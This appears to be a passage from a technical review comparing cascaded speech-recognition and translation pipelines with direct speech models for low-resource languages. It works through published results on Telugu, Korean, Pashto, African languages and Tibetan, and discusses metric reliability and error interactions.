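If the interaction between the two stages is zero, their losses add up. A positive interaction means that the combined loss is larger than the sum of the separate losses, for example because the translator turns small recognition errors into large ones. A negative interaction means that the losses overlap, so the combined loss is smaller than that sum.

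Substitution needs human transcripts and reference answers, which are expensive in a low-resource language. In *SETA*, Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026) avoid needing them by changing the input slightly and checking whether each component's output changes more than it should. They then calculate how often each component breaks its rule when the system fails. They also warn against automatically blaming the first component that breaks a rule, since an earlier one may have passed on a fault that its own rule didn't detect. But their method counts the system as failing whenever any component breaks a rule, even if the final output is right. It is useful for finding suspect components, whereas substitution directly shows how much each one affects the answer.

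### Four pipelines in Telugu

Akkiraju and colleagues published all the scores needed for this calculation. They tested two speech recognisers (IndicWhisper and a version of Meta's Seamless that they had tuned on Telugu) and two translators into English (Seamless and Indic). Gemini 2.5 Flash answered the 2,001 questions and graded the answers from 1 (irrelevant) to 5 (fully correct).

With the human Telugu transcripts, Gemini scored 3.63. These are the scores with one machine stage added:

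| Stage | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Seamless recogniser | 3.40 | 0.23 |
| IndicWhisper recogniser | 3.09 | 0.54 |
| Seamless translator | 2.74 | 0.89 |
| Indic translator | 3.05 | 0.58 |

And these are the four full chains:

| Recogniser | Translator | Score | Total loss | Sum of separate losses | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seamless | Seamless | 2.51 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 0 |
| Seamless | Indic | 2.80 | 0.83 | 0.81 | +0.02 |
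| IndicWhisper | Seamless | 2.44 | 1.19 | 1.43 | −0.24 |
| IndicWhisper | Indic | 2.61 | 1.02 | 1.12 | −0.10 |

The scores come from the paper's results table, and the losses and interactions are calculated from them. Akkiraju and colleagues are right that errors compound across the stages in the sense that each stage adds a loss, but on average the stages didn't amplify each other's losses. Since Telugu spelling is settled, the results mostly show the effect of chaining the stages rather than the effect of inconsistent spelling.

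The two smallest interactions can't be distinguished from zero. Individual scores have a standard deviation of about 1.8, so an average over 2,001 questions has a standard error of about 0.04. An interaction combines four such averages, so its standard error would be about 0.08 if the averages were independent. It is probably smaller because all the runs use the same questions. The −0.24 is therefore very likely a real overlap, but the −0.10 could be due to chance.

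Overlap between the losses is plausible because a question that the recogniser has already badly garbled can't lose much more in translation. Overlap also reduces the benefit of fixing one stage. IndicWhisper's errors lowered the score by 0.54 points when its transcripts went straight to Gemini. In the chain with the Seamless translator, replacing those transcripts with perfect ones would raise the score by only 0.30, from 2.44 to 2.74.

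### Adding losses or multiplying what remains

An interaction of zero doesn't mean that the failures are independent. The lowest possible score is 1, so Gemini's 3.63 is 2.63 points above the minimum. With the Seamless recogniser it kept 91% of those points, and with the Seamless translator 66%. Multiplying the two gives 60%, which predicts a score of 2.59 for the full chain. The actual score was 2.51. Here are the predictions for all four chains:

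| Recogniser and translator | Predicted by adding losses | Predicted by multiplying | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seamless, Seamless | 2.51 | 2.59 | 2.51 |
| Seamless, Indic | 2.82 | 2.87 | 2.80 |
| IndicWhisper, Seamless | 2.20 | 2.38 | 2.44 |
| IndicWhisper, Indic | 2.51 | 2.63 | 2.61 |

Multiplying predicts every score to within 0.08, while adding is off by 0.24 in one case. So multiplying can work fairly well if the rates measure each stage's effect on the final answer. But four chains from one study are limited evidence, and the first two did slightly worse than multiplying predicts. Whether losses seem to amplify each other can depend on whether the team compares the results with the prediction from multiplying or from adding.

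Even with perfect transcripts, Gemini's own errors left it 1.37 points below the maximum, a larger loss than any of the four chains added. A team with this pipeline might therefore gain more from a language model that knows more Telugu quiz answers than from a better recogniser.

### What the averages hide

The Seamless recogniser lowered the score on 11.9% of the questions and raised it on 4.8%. If the average rise and fall were the same size, each would be about 3 points on a scale that spans only 4 points. So where the score changed, the answer probably went from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

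In one of the questions that went wrong, about ringworm, Gemini answered "heat" instead of "fungus". A caller would care about that answer rather than an average loss of 0.23.

Losses also varied by subject. With the Seamless translator, Gemini's score on culture questions fell from 3.76 to 2.42, more than in any other subject. However, answers to some science questions improved. Gemini answered "geology" when asked in Telugu for the name of the study of soil, but gave the correct answer, "pedology", when asked in English.

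Even a good translation can lose information. One question was about "our country's" first satellite. Asked in Telugu, Gemini correctly answered "Aryabhata", India's first satellite. Given the human translation into English, it answered "Sputnik". With human English translations of all the questions, it scored 3.52, only 0.11 below its Telugu score, so most of the 0.89 and 0.58 points lost with the two translators came from translation errors rather than the change of language.

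### When the translator with the better BLEU gives worse answers

A team that chose its translator by BLEU would have made the wrong choice. These are the results for both translators after the Seamless recogniser:

| Translator | BLEU | chrF++ | Gemini's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seamless | 32.18 | 55.54 | 2.51 |
| Indic | 29.10 | 56.18 | 2.80 |

Seamless scores 3 BLEU points higher than Indic, but the answers are clearly better with Indic. This isn't peculiar to Gemini, since the five other language models that Akkiraju and colleagues tested on both chains also did better with Indic. On human transcripts, Seamless also had slightly higher BLEU (37.22 against 36.91) but worse answers.

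Indic scored higher on chrF++ in both comparisons. chrF++ gives partial credit for near misses, which may suit quiz questions full of names, since a language model can often recognise a misspelled name. Akkiraju and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and one comparison of two translators doesn't show that chrF++ is generally the better guide.

BLEU also overestimated how much recognition errors affected Indic. When Seamless transcripts replaced human ones, BLEU fell by 7.8 points for Indic and 5.0 for the Seamless translator, but answer scores fell by almost the same amount for both, 0.25 and 0.23.

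WER ranked the two recognisers correctly but understated the difference between them. IndicWhisper's WER was 35.2%, only 5 points above that of Seamless, but its loss on answers was more than twice as large. Its CER was also more than twice as high (22.4% against 10.1%), so its wrong words were probably further from the right ones and harder for Gemini to guess.

### When translation helps

For Gemini, translating the questions into English was a loss. For weaker models it was often a gain:

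| Language model | Human Telugu transcript | Same transcript, Indic translation | Seamless recogniser, Indic translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.63 | 3.05 | 2.80 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2.55 | 2.67 | 2.45 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.01 | 2.38 | 2.13 |
| Sarvam-M | 1.98 | 2.39 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.43 | 1.96 | 1.79 |

Gemma 3 12B did better on the output of a full chain, which contained errors from both a recogniser and a translator, than on perfect Telugu text. Its English is evidently so much better than its Telugu that the gain from translation outweighs the errors. Even Sarvam-M, which specialises in Indian languages, gained from translation. The loss from a translator therefore depends on the language model it is paired with, and can be negative.

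*Multilingual Reasoning Cascades Need More Context* (2026) found a similar pattern with text in 30 low-resource languages. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 70.7% in a standard cascade and 64.4% end to end, and Mistral 7B averaged 51.8% and 47.0%. With Llama, the cascade led by 17 points in Malayalam but trailed by 10 in Lithuanian. Scores for individual languages differ in steps of 3.3 points, so each is probably based on only about 30 questions.

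The language model also affects the interaction. With Gemma 3 4B, the Seamless recogniser lowered the score on Telugu text by only 0.05 points, because the model could answer few of the questions anyway. After Indic translation, the same recogniser lowered the score by 0.17. That gives an interaction of +0.12, although neither the recogniser nor the translator had changed. A team that measures its recogniser's loss with a weak language model may decide that recognition hardly matters, then find that it does after upgrading the model.

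Bu and colleagues also found large differences between models. They measured how much more a pipeline gained from access to the original problem when there was a fault than when there wasn't. In the same pipeline, the extra gain was 5 percentage points with one model and 40 with another.

### How reliable the answer scores are

All the Telugu results depend on Gemini's grading. To check it, five native speakers rated 400 answers from four models to a sample of 100 questions. These are the correlations between each automatic method and the average human rating:

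| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 12B as judge | 0.81 |
| Word overlap with the reference answer | 0.49 |
| Exact match with the reference answer | 0.37 |

Exact match does badly because it rejects correct answers that are written differently from the reference. For one question, the reference was "March twenty-three" and Gemini answered "March 23". Gemma 3 12B, acting as judge, also gave this answer the lowest score. So an LLM judge can penalize a correct answer for its form, as WER does with valid spellings.

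Replacing Gemini with Gemma 3 12B as the judge changed the scores of two-thirds of Gemini's answers, while replacing the human transcripts with the Seamless recogniser's output changed the scores of only a sixth. Losses measured with different judges are therefore not comparable.

Gemini scored bad answers too high and good ones too low, which would make the differences between runs look smaller than they are. Subtracting one score from another removes a single judge's bias only if that bias is constant. Gemini also graded its own answers. The raters checked only answers to Telugu questions, so they didn't establish how well Gemini grades answers to translated ones.

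### One recogniser and four language models in Korean

The Telugu study varied the recogniser and the translator. Jung and Choi instead kept one recogniser, Whisper large-v3, and varied the noise and the language model. They had a synthesiser read 1,500 Korean questions aloud, added background noise at seven levels, and gave each transcript to four language models along with a written passage that contained the answer. The score is F1, which here measures how much the answer overlaps with the reference answer:

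| | Human text | Clean speech | Moderate noise | Heavy noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recogniser's CER | – | 3.2% | 6.9% | 49.8% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 0.663 | 0.652 | 0.636 | 0.469 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.819 | 0.813 | 0.795 | 0.518 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.849 | 0.841 | 0.824 | 0.580 |
| EXAONE 3.5 32B | 0.870 | 0.863 | 0.839 | 0.586 |

(In the last column, the noise is ten times as powerful as the speech.)

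The models differ in ability, but each kept a similar share of its oracle score, averaging about 99% with very light noise, 96% with moderate noise and 67% with heavy noise. Jung and Choi conclude that the main limit is information lost in recognition, which a stronger language model can do little to restore.

The Telugu scores partly support this. With human text, all five language models scored above the minimum. They kept 70% to 79% of those points above the minimum with IndicWhisper's transcripts, and 77% to 91% with the Seamless recogniser's transcripts. A recogniser may therefore cause roughly the same proportional loss in different language models, whereas a translator can lower one model's score and raise another's.

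The Korean percentages are probably too favourable for a voice service. The passage stayed free of errors, so the models may have found the answer there even when they couldn't make out the question. That would explain how they kept two-thirds of their score with half the characters wrong. A caller to a health line doesn't supply a passage like this. The speech was also synthetic and used a single voice.

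Jung and Choi separately examined 1,206 transcripts with exactly one wrong character. In one of them, a question about the calendar of the Qing dynasty became a question about the "first" dynasty. Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.647 on these transcripts, compared with 0.819 on the human text of all the questions. Some of the gap may exist because these questions were harder to begin with, but the paper doesn't give a separate score for their human text.

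The researchers also told the language models that the question came from a recogniser and might contain errors, though this warning couldn't restore words missing from the transcript. The warning made almost no difference to the two larger models, and it lowered average F1 by 0.008 for Qwen2.5 7B and by 0.037 for SOLAR.

Transcription errors also affect some tasks more than others. *PARSA-Bench* (2026), a set of Persian tests for models that take audio, compares each model's transcription errors with its answers item by item. On tasks that depend on the words, such as translation and reading comprehension, answers got steadily worse as transcription got worse. The link was much weaker for tasks that depend on tone of voice or cultural knowledge. Giving models the correct transcript helped most on the items with the worst transcription.

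### Whether component rankings hold across pipelines

In *Speech-to-Speech Translation Pipelines for Conversations in Low-Resource Languages*, Popescu-Belis, Allemann and colleagues (2025) tested more than 60 pipelines between French and either Turkish or Pashto, and found that a component's rank was generally independent of the rest of the pipeline. Where this holds, a team can choose the recogniser and translator separately instead of testing every combination. The systems are meant for conversations at places such as clinics and welfare offices, but the test recordings are of people reading dialogues aloud in quiet rooms.

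Their results for Turkish into French mostly support this. Google's translator led NLLB by a similar COMET margin whichever recogniser came first:

| Turkish recogniser | WER | COMET with Google | COMET with NLLB | Google's lead in COMET | Google's lead in BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, tuned | 9% | 89.4 | 85.0 | 4.4 | 17.7 |
| Whisper | 14% | 89.6 | 85.9 | 3.7 | 15.8 |
| Microsoft | 15% | 87.9 | 84.0 | 3.9 | 14.7 |
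| Google | 31% | 87.3 | 83.8 | 3.5 | 8.8 |
| MMS | 40% | 83.2 | 79.4 | 3.8 | 10.8 |

The choice of recogniser hardly affects the gap between translators in COMET scores, whereas Google's lead in BLEU falls by as much as half when the recogniser is worse. The ranking is the same under both metrics, but the estimated benefit of switching translators differs.

Popescu-Belis and colleagues report one exception to the translator ranking for Turkish, in which a tuned version of NLLB beats Microsoft's translator on the output of Google's recogniser. This looks like a copying error, because Microsoft has the higher score in two of the paper's other tables.

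Speech recognizers may rank in the same order with every translator, yet not in the order WER predicts. Tuning Whisper on the researchers' own data reduced its Turkish WER from 14% to 9%, but COMET was slightly lower with all four translators. BLEU rose with two of them and fell with the other two. Tuning might have brought the transcripts closer to the reference in ways that don't help a translator, such as spelling or punctuation. The COMET differences are under 1 point, so it is safer to conclude that tuning didn't help translation than that it harmed it.

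The ranking broke down in Pashto, where recognition was much worse. Microsoft's recogniser had a WER of 45%, Google's 89% and Whisper's 92%. These are the scores for translation into French:

| Pashto recogniser | COMET with Google | COMET with Microsoft | BLEU with Google | BLEU with Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 77.5 | 75.1 | 26.0 | 21.4 |
| Whisper | 57.2 | 55.1 | 9.1 | 8.4 |
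| Google | 54.0 | 54.3 | 4.2 | 6.6 |

Microsoft's translator did better on the output of Google's recogniser, but that output was so poor that neither translator produced anything usable. A team in that position should fix recognition before it compares translators.

Pashto also has many harmless spelling differences, such as the two forms of *yeh*, so part of its WER may not be real error. But the very low translation scores after two of the recognisers show that much of the error was real, or at least that the translators couldn't handle the text. Without translations of human transcripts, the study can't separate these explanations or measure the loss at each stage.

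### Oracle text when spelling isn't fixed

In a language without standard spelling, a human transcript is correct but may not be the best input for the next stage. If transcribers write *bikos* and the translator's training text has only *because*, the oracle score will be too low. A recogniser that writes *because* could then score higher than the oracle, so its loss would be negative despite its recognition errors.

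A team can deal with this by preparing a third version of each transcript. Someone listens to the recording and corrects the wrong words in the recogniser's output, but leaves its accepted spellings alone. The team also converts the human transcript to the spelling in the next stage's training text, and uses that as the oracle. With invented scores, the results might look like this:

| Input to the next stage | Words | Spelling | Score |
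|---|---|---|---|
| Converted human transcript | Correct | Familiar to the next stage | 3.6 |
| Corrected recogniser output | Correct | The recogniser's | 3.3 |
| Raw recogniser output | Some wrong | The recogniser's | 3.1 |

Of the 0.5-point loss, 0.3 comes from spelling that the next stage handles badly and 0.2 from wrong words. A better recogniser that spelled words the same way could recover at most 0.2, so the team should first try adding a spelling converter or retraining the next stage. If the first two scores were equal, the spelling would cause no loss, and only the wrong words would need fixing. None of the studies above made this comparison, but it requires no new recordings, and correcting existing output takes less work than transcribing from scratch.

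## Choosing between separate stages and a single speech model

Most pipelines pass on only the recogniser's top transcript. A developer can instead pass on more than that, or drop the transcript and train one model to go directly from speech to a translation or an answer.

### What can pass between stages

The smallest change is to pass on a ranked list of candidate transcripts with their probabilities. Suppose the recogniser had produced two candidates for the Telugu ringworm question, with the correct one second. The numbers here are invented:

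| Transcript | Recogniser's probability | Best translation | Translator's probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sāmar vēṭa valla kalugutumdi | 0.55 | Is Samar caused by hunting? | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| tāmara vēṭi valla kalugutumdi | 0.45 | What causes ringworm? | 0.80 | 0.36 |

An ordinary pipeline translates only the first transcript, so the question becomes one about Samar. If the pipeline translates both transcripts and multiplies each one's probability by that of its best translation, the second transcript scores higher. The first transcript makes little sense, so the translator spreads its probability over many possible wordings and gives the best one only 0.40.

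In full, the probability of a translation y given the audio a is a sum over the possible transcripts x:

P(y | a) = Σ P(x | a) × P(y | x)

An ordinary pipeline keeps only one term of this sum, and the terms it drops matter more when spelling is unstable. In the earlier example of free spelling, a wrong word was chosen because the right word's probability was split among three spellings. If the translator gives all three spellings the same translation, their terms add up to 0.60, which is more than the wrong word's 0.40. If it can translate only the most common spelling, the right meaning gets only 0.30 and the wrong word is still chosen.

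Extra candidate transcripts don't help when the wrong one also makes sense. A translator may assign the same confidence to a sentence about a "lecture" as to one about a "ledger", and the choice then depends on the recogniser's ranking. This may be one reason Min and colleagues gained only 0.1 BLEU when they gave a translator five English candidates at once.

A lattice, like the network of spellings that Karita and colleagues used for scoring, holds many more candidate transcripts than a short list and takes little space. Each branch carries a word and its probability, so ten positions with two options each need only 20 branches to hold 1,024 transcripts. But ordinary translation systems take plain text, so a team has to adapt one to accept lattices. Recognisers like Whisper, which generate text one unit at a time, also tend to produce a short list of candidates rather than a lattice.

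A direct model doesn't have to pass text between its parts. *MCAT* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a speech language model of this kind for 70 languages. Whisper's encoder turns 30 seconds of sound into 1,500 lists of numbers. A smaller network, the adapter, condenses these into 30 lists, which the language model processes as if they were 30 pieces of text. Those numbers can carry several readings of an unclear word at once, as well as non-verbal information such as pitch and pauses.

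### What each design gains

A direct model can avoid a decision about spelling. In Nigerian Pidgin, *because* and *bikos* are spellings of the same spoken word, so a model trained on recordings paired with English translations doesn't need a standard spelling. For Rohingya, a team could record people talking and have bilingual speakers translate the recordings into English, without settling on Hanifi, Latin or Bengali letters. This helps only when the model translates from these languages. A model that translates from English into Rohingya still needs a script and spelling for its output, unless it produces speech without text.

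The audio also contains information that writing leaves out, such as the pauses that show where a sentence ends. In Igbo, pitch can distinguish one word from another, but Maltais and colleagues note that modern writers often omit the tone marks. A direct model receives the pitch even if a transcript would omit it.

A direct model that receives the pitch of speech may not use it. In *Ti-Audio*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a direct model for Tibetan and also trained it to identify a speaker's emotion from five options. Its average recall was 22.3%, compared with 20% for guessing and 30.3% for Gemini 3 Flash. Ti-Audio was trained on only 2.7 hours of emotional speech, so more data might help.

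Speech-to-speech systems have a similar weakness. In the challenge described in Ward, de Korte and colleagues (2026), *The Interspeech 2026 Challenge on Transfer of Pragmatic Intent in Speech-to-Speech Translation*, systems had to carry over what speakers mean by the way they say something, and the best one scored 1.2 points below humans on a five-point scale. According to *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation* (2026), the usual automatic measures fall short on prosody and gender agreement even when they have access to the audio. A team that picks a direct model because it handles tone well will therefore need people to listen to the results.

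The strongest argument for a pipeline is that its recogniser and translator can learn from separate datasets, one of transcribed speech and the other of translated text. A direct model needs recordings paired with translations, which are usually scarcer.

A team can also replace one part of a pipeline and keep the rest. Wang and colleagues tried several models for translating the output of the same Tibetan speech recogniser. Switching from DeepSeek V3.1 to Gemini 3 Flash nearly doubled the BLEU score, from 11.1 to 21.3.

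With separate stages, a reviewer who reads the language can check the transcript to see whether a bad answer began with a wrong word. The team can also substitute a correct transcript to measure how much recognition errors worsen the answers. With a direct model, the reviewer has only the recording and the answer.

### Whether direct models still transcribe

Some direct models produce an explicit transcript. MCAT, for example, writes a transcript and then a translation in a single pass. Its training also follows the order of a pipeline. The model first learns to transcribe, then to translate from the audio and transcript together, and finally to produce both from the audio alone.

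Ti-Audio can translate without writing a transcript, but its small recognition component was trained on transcripts. This component finds the moments in the recording where a written unit is most evident, and the adapter uses those moments to select what to pass to the language model. Building both systems therefore still required transcripts in some spelling. Variant spellings may do less harm in Ti-Audio because the component mainly selects moments and doesn't pass on words.

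It is harder to tell whether a model that outputs only a translation forms something like a transcript internally. In the Persian results in *PARSA-Bench*, answers that depended on the words got worse as the same model's transcription got worse, which is consistent with an internal transcript. But a recording that is hard to make out would cause both problems even without one.

Results in *End-to-end Automatic Speech Recognition and Speech Translation* (Luu and Bojar, 2025), however, hint that a single model's translation does not depend entirely on its written transcript. Their best English–German model produces a transcript and a translation together. On one test set, its transcript had a WER of 22.6%, compared with 11.8% for Whisper, yet its translation scored only 2.2 BLEU points below that of a pipeline built on Whisper. The gap would probably be larger if the translation relied on the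 transcript alone. A reviewer therefore can't assume that such a model translated the transcript it printed.

For a stronger test, researchers could train a small program to read the spoken words from the model's internal activity, then alter the activity for one word and check whether the translation changes to match. Shim and colleagues did something similar for script in Whisper. Nobody seems to have done it for words in a speech language model using a language without standard spelling, where the answer would matter most. If such a model represents words internally in written form, variant spellings could compete inside it just as they do in a recogniser.

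### Comparisons that tuned only the direct model

Published comparisons of the two designs disagree, partly because many of them gave one side more preparation than the other.

Maltais and colleagues had 284 people read news sentences aloud in Hausa, Igbo, Yorùbá, Nigerian Pidgin and English. Their pipeline chained Meta's Omnilingual ASR with NLLB, both as released. The direct model was SeamlessM4T-v2, which they tested as released and after tuning on 31 to 61 hours of their own recordings per language. They also gave the audio to Gemini with a few example translations. These are the scores for translation into English on SSA-COMET, a version of COMET for African languages:

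| | Hausa | Igbo | Yorùbá | Pidgin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline, as released | 54.1 | 42.9 | 50.6 | 54.2 |
| SeamlessM4T-v2, as released | 14.6 | 20.6 | 57.0 | 44.6 |
| SeamlessM4T-v2, tuned on each language | 54.9 | 52.4 | 60.3 | 50.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.1 | 41.0 | 51.2 | 62.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 69.4 | 56.2 | 65.9 | 66.7 |

(NLLB doesn't support Pidgin, so the pipeline used Tiny Aya, a small multilingual language model, for that language.)

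Maltais and colleagues report that direct models and audio language models consistently outperform pipelines. Gemini 3.1 does lead everywhere, but the case for SeamlessM4T is weaker. Without tuning, SeamlessM4T beat the pipeline only in Yorùbá, and in Hausa, tuning only brought it level with the untuned pipeline. The study doesn't show how well the pipeline would have done if tuned on the same recordings.

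In Pidgin, the direct model tuned on that language alone did worse than the pipeline, and a version tuned on all four languages together beat the pipeline by only 1.8 points. In Igbo and Yorùbá, the models tuned on one language led by nearly 10 points. Pidgin has the least settled spelling of the four, so a direct model should have gained most there if avoiding the spelling decision were a large benefit. But Pidgin also had the fewest hours of training speech, and its closeness to English made the task easier for the pipeline.

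In the other direction, from English speech into Hausa, the choice of metric decides the winner:

| | SSA-COMET | chrF++ |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 47.6 | 50.0 |
| SeamlessM4T-v2, tuned on all four languages | 53.4 | 14.5 |

A chrF++ score of 14.5 suggests that much of the direct model's output wasn't Hausa. When Maltais and colleagues read SeamlessM4T's output, they found many sentences still in the source language. SSA-COMET gave such output moderately good scores, so a team that relied on it alone could choose a system that often fails to translate.

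Bilingual speakers rated spoken translations into English from Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá on a scale of 0 to 100. The pipeline averaged 66, well ahead of the tuned direct model, SeamlessM4T, at 31, while Gemini averaged 88. The test used an older version of SeamlessM4T because the newer one can't be tuned for speech output, so the ratings are weak evidence about the model in the first table. Gemini 3.1 produced English text and a separate synthesiser turned it into speech, so the top-rated system was also a pipeline, with two stages and no source-language transcript.

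The two designs also make different mistakes. In translations from English, the pipeline's errors were mostly in numbers, symbols and punctuation. The audio language model made few errors in numbers and names but more in verbs and adverbs. For a service that communicates doses and dates, this difference may matter more than a few COMET points.

Luu and Bojar favor the pipeline, but their study has the same imbalance. Their direct model joined Whisper's encoder to Google's Gemma 2 language model and was trained on about 400 hours of TED talks from the MuST-C collection. The pipeline used Whisper and NLLB as released.

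| Test set | Pipeline BLEU | Direct BLEU | Pipeline COMET | Direct COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuST-C, version 2 | 39.84 | 41.33 | 83.00 | 84.22 |
| MuST-C, version 3 | 40.30 | 41.16 | 82.49 | 83.65 |
| IWSLT 2021 | 43.84 | 40.76 | 64.47 | 70.51 |
| IWSLT 2022 | 41.86 | 39.64 | 65.32 | 70.34 |

The paper concludes that pipelines are still the best approach, but its direct model has a higher COMET score than the pipeline on all four test sets. The direct model has a higher BLEU score on only two of them, both from the collection it was tuned on.

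The COMET scores on the last two sets are also doubtful. The pipeline's COMET is about 18 points lower there than on MuST-C, while its BLEU is slightly higher. Before calculating COMET, Luu and Bojar used a program to re-split the output to match the reference sentences, and an error in that step could cause such a drop. The BLEU scores in the table were calculated over each test set as one long document, so they don't depend on the re-splitting.

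### Comparisons that tuned both

Dauvet, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Speech Translation for Low-Resource Languages*, come closer to an equal contest. They translated ten languages into English and tuned both designs on the same recordings, roughly 10 hours per language from FLEURS. For the pipeline, they tuned Whisper large-v3 and left NLLB unchanged. Some of the BLEU scores:

| | Pipeline, as released | Pipeline, tuned | SeamlessM4T, tuned | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
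|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 27.79 | 31.48 | 28.71 | 35.38 |
| Malayalam | 1.32 | 28.45 | 25.95 | 30.31 |
| Swahili | 25.01 | 28.38 | 31.22 | 31.91 |
| Hausa | 3.36 | 20.05 | 6.07 | 16.29 |
| Yorùbá | 2.62 | 11.18 | 15.36 | 7.35 |
| Igbo | 1.80 | 13.93 | 11.65 | 2.19 |
| Luganda | 4.07 | 13.35 | 18.92 | 11.93 |
| Average of all ten | 11.69 | 22.24 | 21.28 | 22.09 |

Tuning almost doubled the pipeline's average score. Compared with the pipeline as released, the direct model would have seemed much better. After tuning, the pipeline was ahead in six languages and the direct model in four. The pipeline led by one point on average, but only because of Hausa, which SeamlessM4T doesn't support. Without Hausa, the direct model would be ahead by half a point.

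The jump in Malayalam probably occurred because the untuned pipeline had been sending NLLB text in the wrong script. Rahman found that Whisper large-v3 wrote almost none of its Malayalam output in Malayalam script. A comparison with that pipeline would have measured this fault rather than a weakness of pipelines in general. The Bemba pipeline built by Al Farouq and colleagues was just as misleading a baseline before tuning.

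Dauvet and colleagues also compared recipes for tuning the recogniser:

| Recipe | Average WER | Average BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 11.69 |
| The target language only | 45.9% | 21.26 |
| A group of five languages, then the target language | 45.0% | 21.34 |
| The same, followed by a model that corrects transcripts | 40.5% | 22.24 |

Tuning the recogniser on the target language alone gave nearly all the gain for that language. Training on the whole group first made little difference to that result, but it greatly improved results for the other languages in the group. A recogniser tuned on only one Indian language led to an average of 5.5 BLEU on the other four, compared with 19.8 when it was first trained on all five. This difference matters for a service whose callers switch between neighbouring languages. The corrector helped on average, but in Punjabi it raised WER from 32.7%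 to 43.1%.

For the African languages, they also tried adding up to 20 hours of speech from other collections. The first extra hour made the Hausa translations worse (from 18.45 BLEU to 16.87), 2.5 to 10 hours brought improvements, and further hours added little or nothing. They conclude that more data is not always better. But the added recordings differed from the FLEURS test recordings, so the result may be due more to that mismatch than to the amount of data.

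In Tibetan, the direct model scored slightly higher than the best pipeline. Wang and colleagues trained Ti-Audio on about 460 hours of speech in three dialects and compared it with pipelines that combined a tuned recogniser with various translators. Ti-Audio averaged 22.05 BLEU, compared with 21.32 for the best pipeline, which used Gemini 3 Flash. That pipeline did slightly better in the Amdo dialect (20.80 against 20.59).

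Wang and colleagues credit the single model with limiting the spread of recognition errors. However, Ti-Audio also recognised speech more accurately, with a WER of 14.5% against 26.8% for the pipeline's recogniser. Gemini scored 25.99 with perfect transcripts, 4.67 points more than with the pipeline's own. If that gap shrank in proportion to WER, transcripts as good as Ti-Audio's would raise the pipeline's score to about 23.5, higher than Ti-Audio's.

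The same calculation gives a different result with CER. The two recognisers have similar CERs (9.8% and 10.8%), which puts the pipeline at about 21.7, just behind the single model. Giving Ti-Audio's own transcripts to Gemini would have settled which approach is better.

*GMU Systems for the IWSLT 2025 Low-Resource Speech Translation Shared Task* describes another fairly even comparison, from a shared test at IWSLT, a conference on spoken-language translation. A team at George Mason University tuned one base model, SeamlessM4T-v2, as a recogniser, as a translator and as a direct model. They chained the first two into a pipeline, so both designs started from the same model. Direct tuning gave strong results for every language pair except Quechua.

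The data may explain the exception. For Quechua, IWSLT lists nearly 50 hours of transcribed speech from earlier years, but translations seem to exist for much less of it. A recogniser can learn from all the transcribed speech, whereas a direct translation model can use only the translated part.

Chellaf, Elleuch and colleagues (2025) built both a pipeline of separate stages and a single speech model for Tunisian Arabic and for Fongbé, a language of Benin, but only a pipeline for North Levantine Arabic.

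### Comparisons that tuned neither

Jeon, Maltais and colleagues (2026), in *VoxSumm*, set a harder task, in which a system receives a long spoken news article in one language and has to summarise it in one sentence in another. In their pipeline, Omnilingual ASR transcribed the speech, Gemini 3.1 Pro summarised the transcript, and a second copy of Gemini translated the summary. The direct system was Gemini 3.1 Pro working from the audio. They tested 24 target languages and scored the results with BERTScore, which compares meanings word by word using a neural network, and xCOMET, a relative of COMET:

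| | BERTScore | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 0.688 | 0.244 |
| Gemini from audio, no examples | 0.691 | 0.302 |

Jeon and colleagues attribute the pipeline's lower scores to errors that spread from stage to stage. The BERTScore gap is very small, and the pipeline scored slightly higher in some languages, including Japanese and Thai. The xCOMET gap is clearer, but the pipeline also used separate calls for summary and translation, so the recogniser may not be the cause.

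A larger limitation for low-resource speech is that the comparison's spoken articles were all in English, read by a synthesiser in a fixed voice. Languages like Amharic and Sinhala appeared only in the output. In a separate test, Qwen3-Omni, an open model that takes audio, scored 0.682 from the original written articles and 0.666 from the speech, which suggests that a good transcript helps.

Telugu is a better guide to low-resource input. In Telugu, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 3.28 on Akkiraju and colleagues' questions when it worked directly from the audio. It scored 3.40 with transcripts from one speech recogniser and 3.09 with transcripts from another.

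### Language coverage and paired speech

A model may cover a language well in writing but hardly at all in speech. Gemini 3 Flash scored 25.99 BLEU on written Tibetan and 2.81 on spoken Tibetan. Transcribing the speech with a Tibetan recogniser first raised the spoken score to 21.32. A team can check for this gap before building anything by testing a model on recordings and on human transcripts of the same sentences. If the model does well on the transcripts but badly on the recordings, a local recogniser is more useful than a direct speech model from elsewhere.

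Coverage also changes quickly. Dauvet and colleagues advise using audio language models only for languages with ample training data, which fits Gemini 2.0 Flash's score of 2.19 BLEU on Igbo. Maltais and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 scored below the tuned SeamlessM4T in Igbo and Yorùbá, but Gemini 3.1 scored above it in both. The advice may therefore be out of date for those two languages, though the Tibetan result shows that it still holds for some others.

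There is no fixed number of hours of training data at which a direct model becomes practical. Du and colleagues used about 10 hours of translated speech per language for MCAT, but their model started from Whisper's encoder and a large language model and had already been trained to transcribe other recordings. Versions of Ti-Audio trained on a single Tibetan dialect had between 115 and 217 hours and scored only 7 to 10 BLEU on that dialect, compared with 21 to 23 for the version trained on all three. The version with 217 hours also had a WER of 108% on its own dialect, which suggests that its training went wrong rather than that it had too little data.

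A team could use the data for the 2026 IWSLT task to train either separate stages or a single model. IWSLT lists 180 hours of translated speech in Bemba, more than 130 in Mapuzugun (spoken in Chile and Argentina), 30 in Central Kurdish and 26 in Bhojpuri. Teams may submit translations without transcripts. The official scores ignore capitals and punctuation, so they won't measure whether a single model makes better use of pauses.

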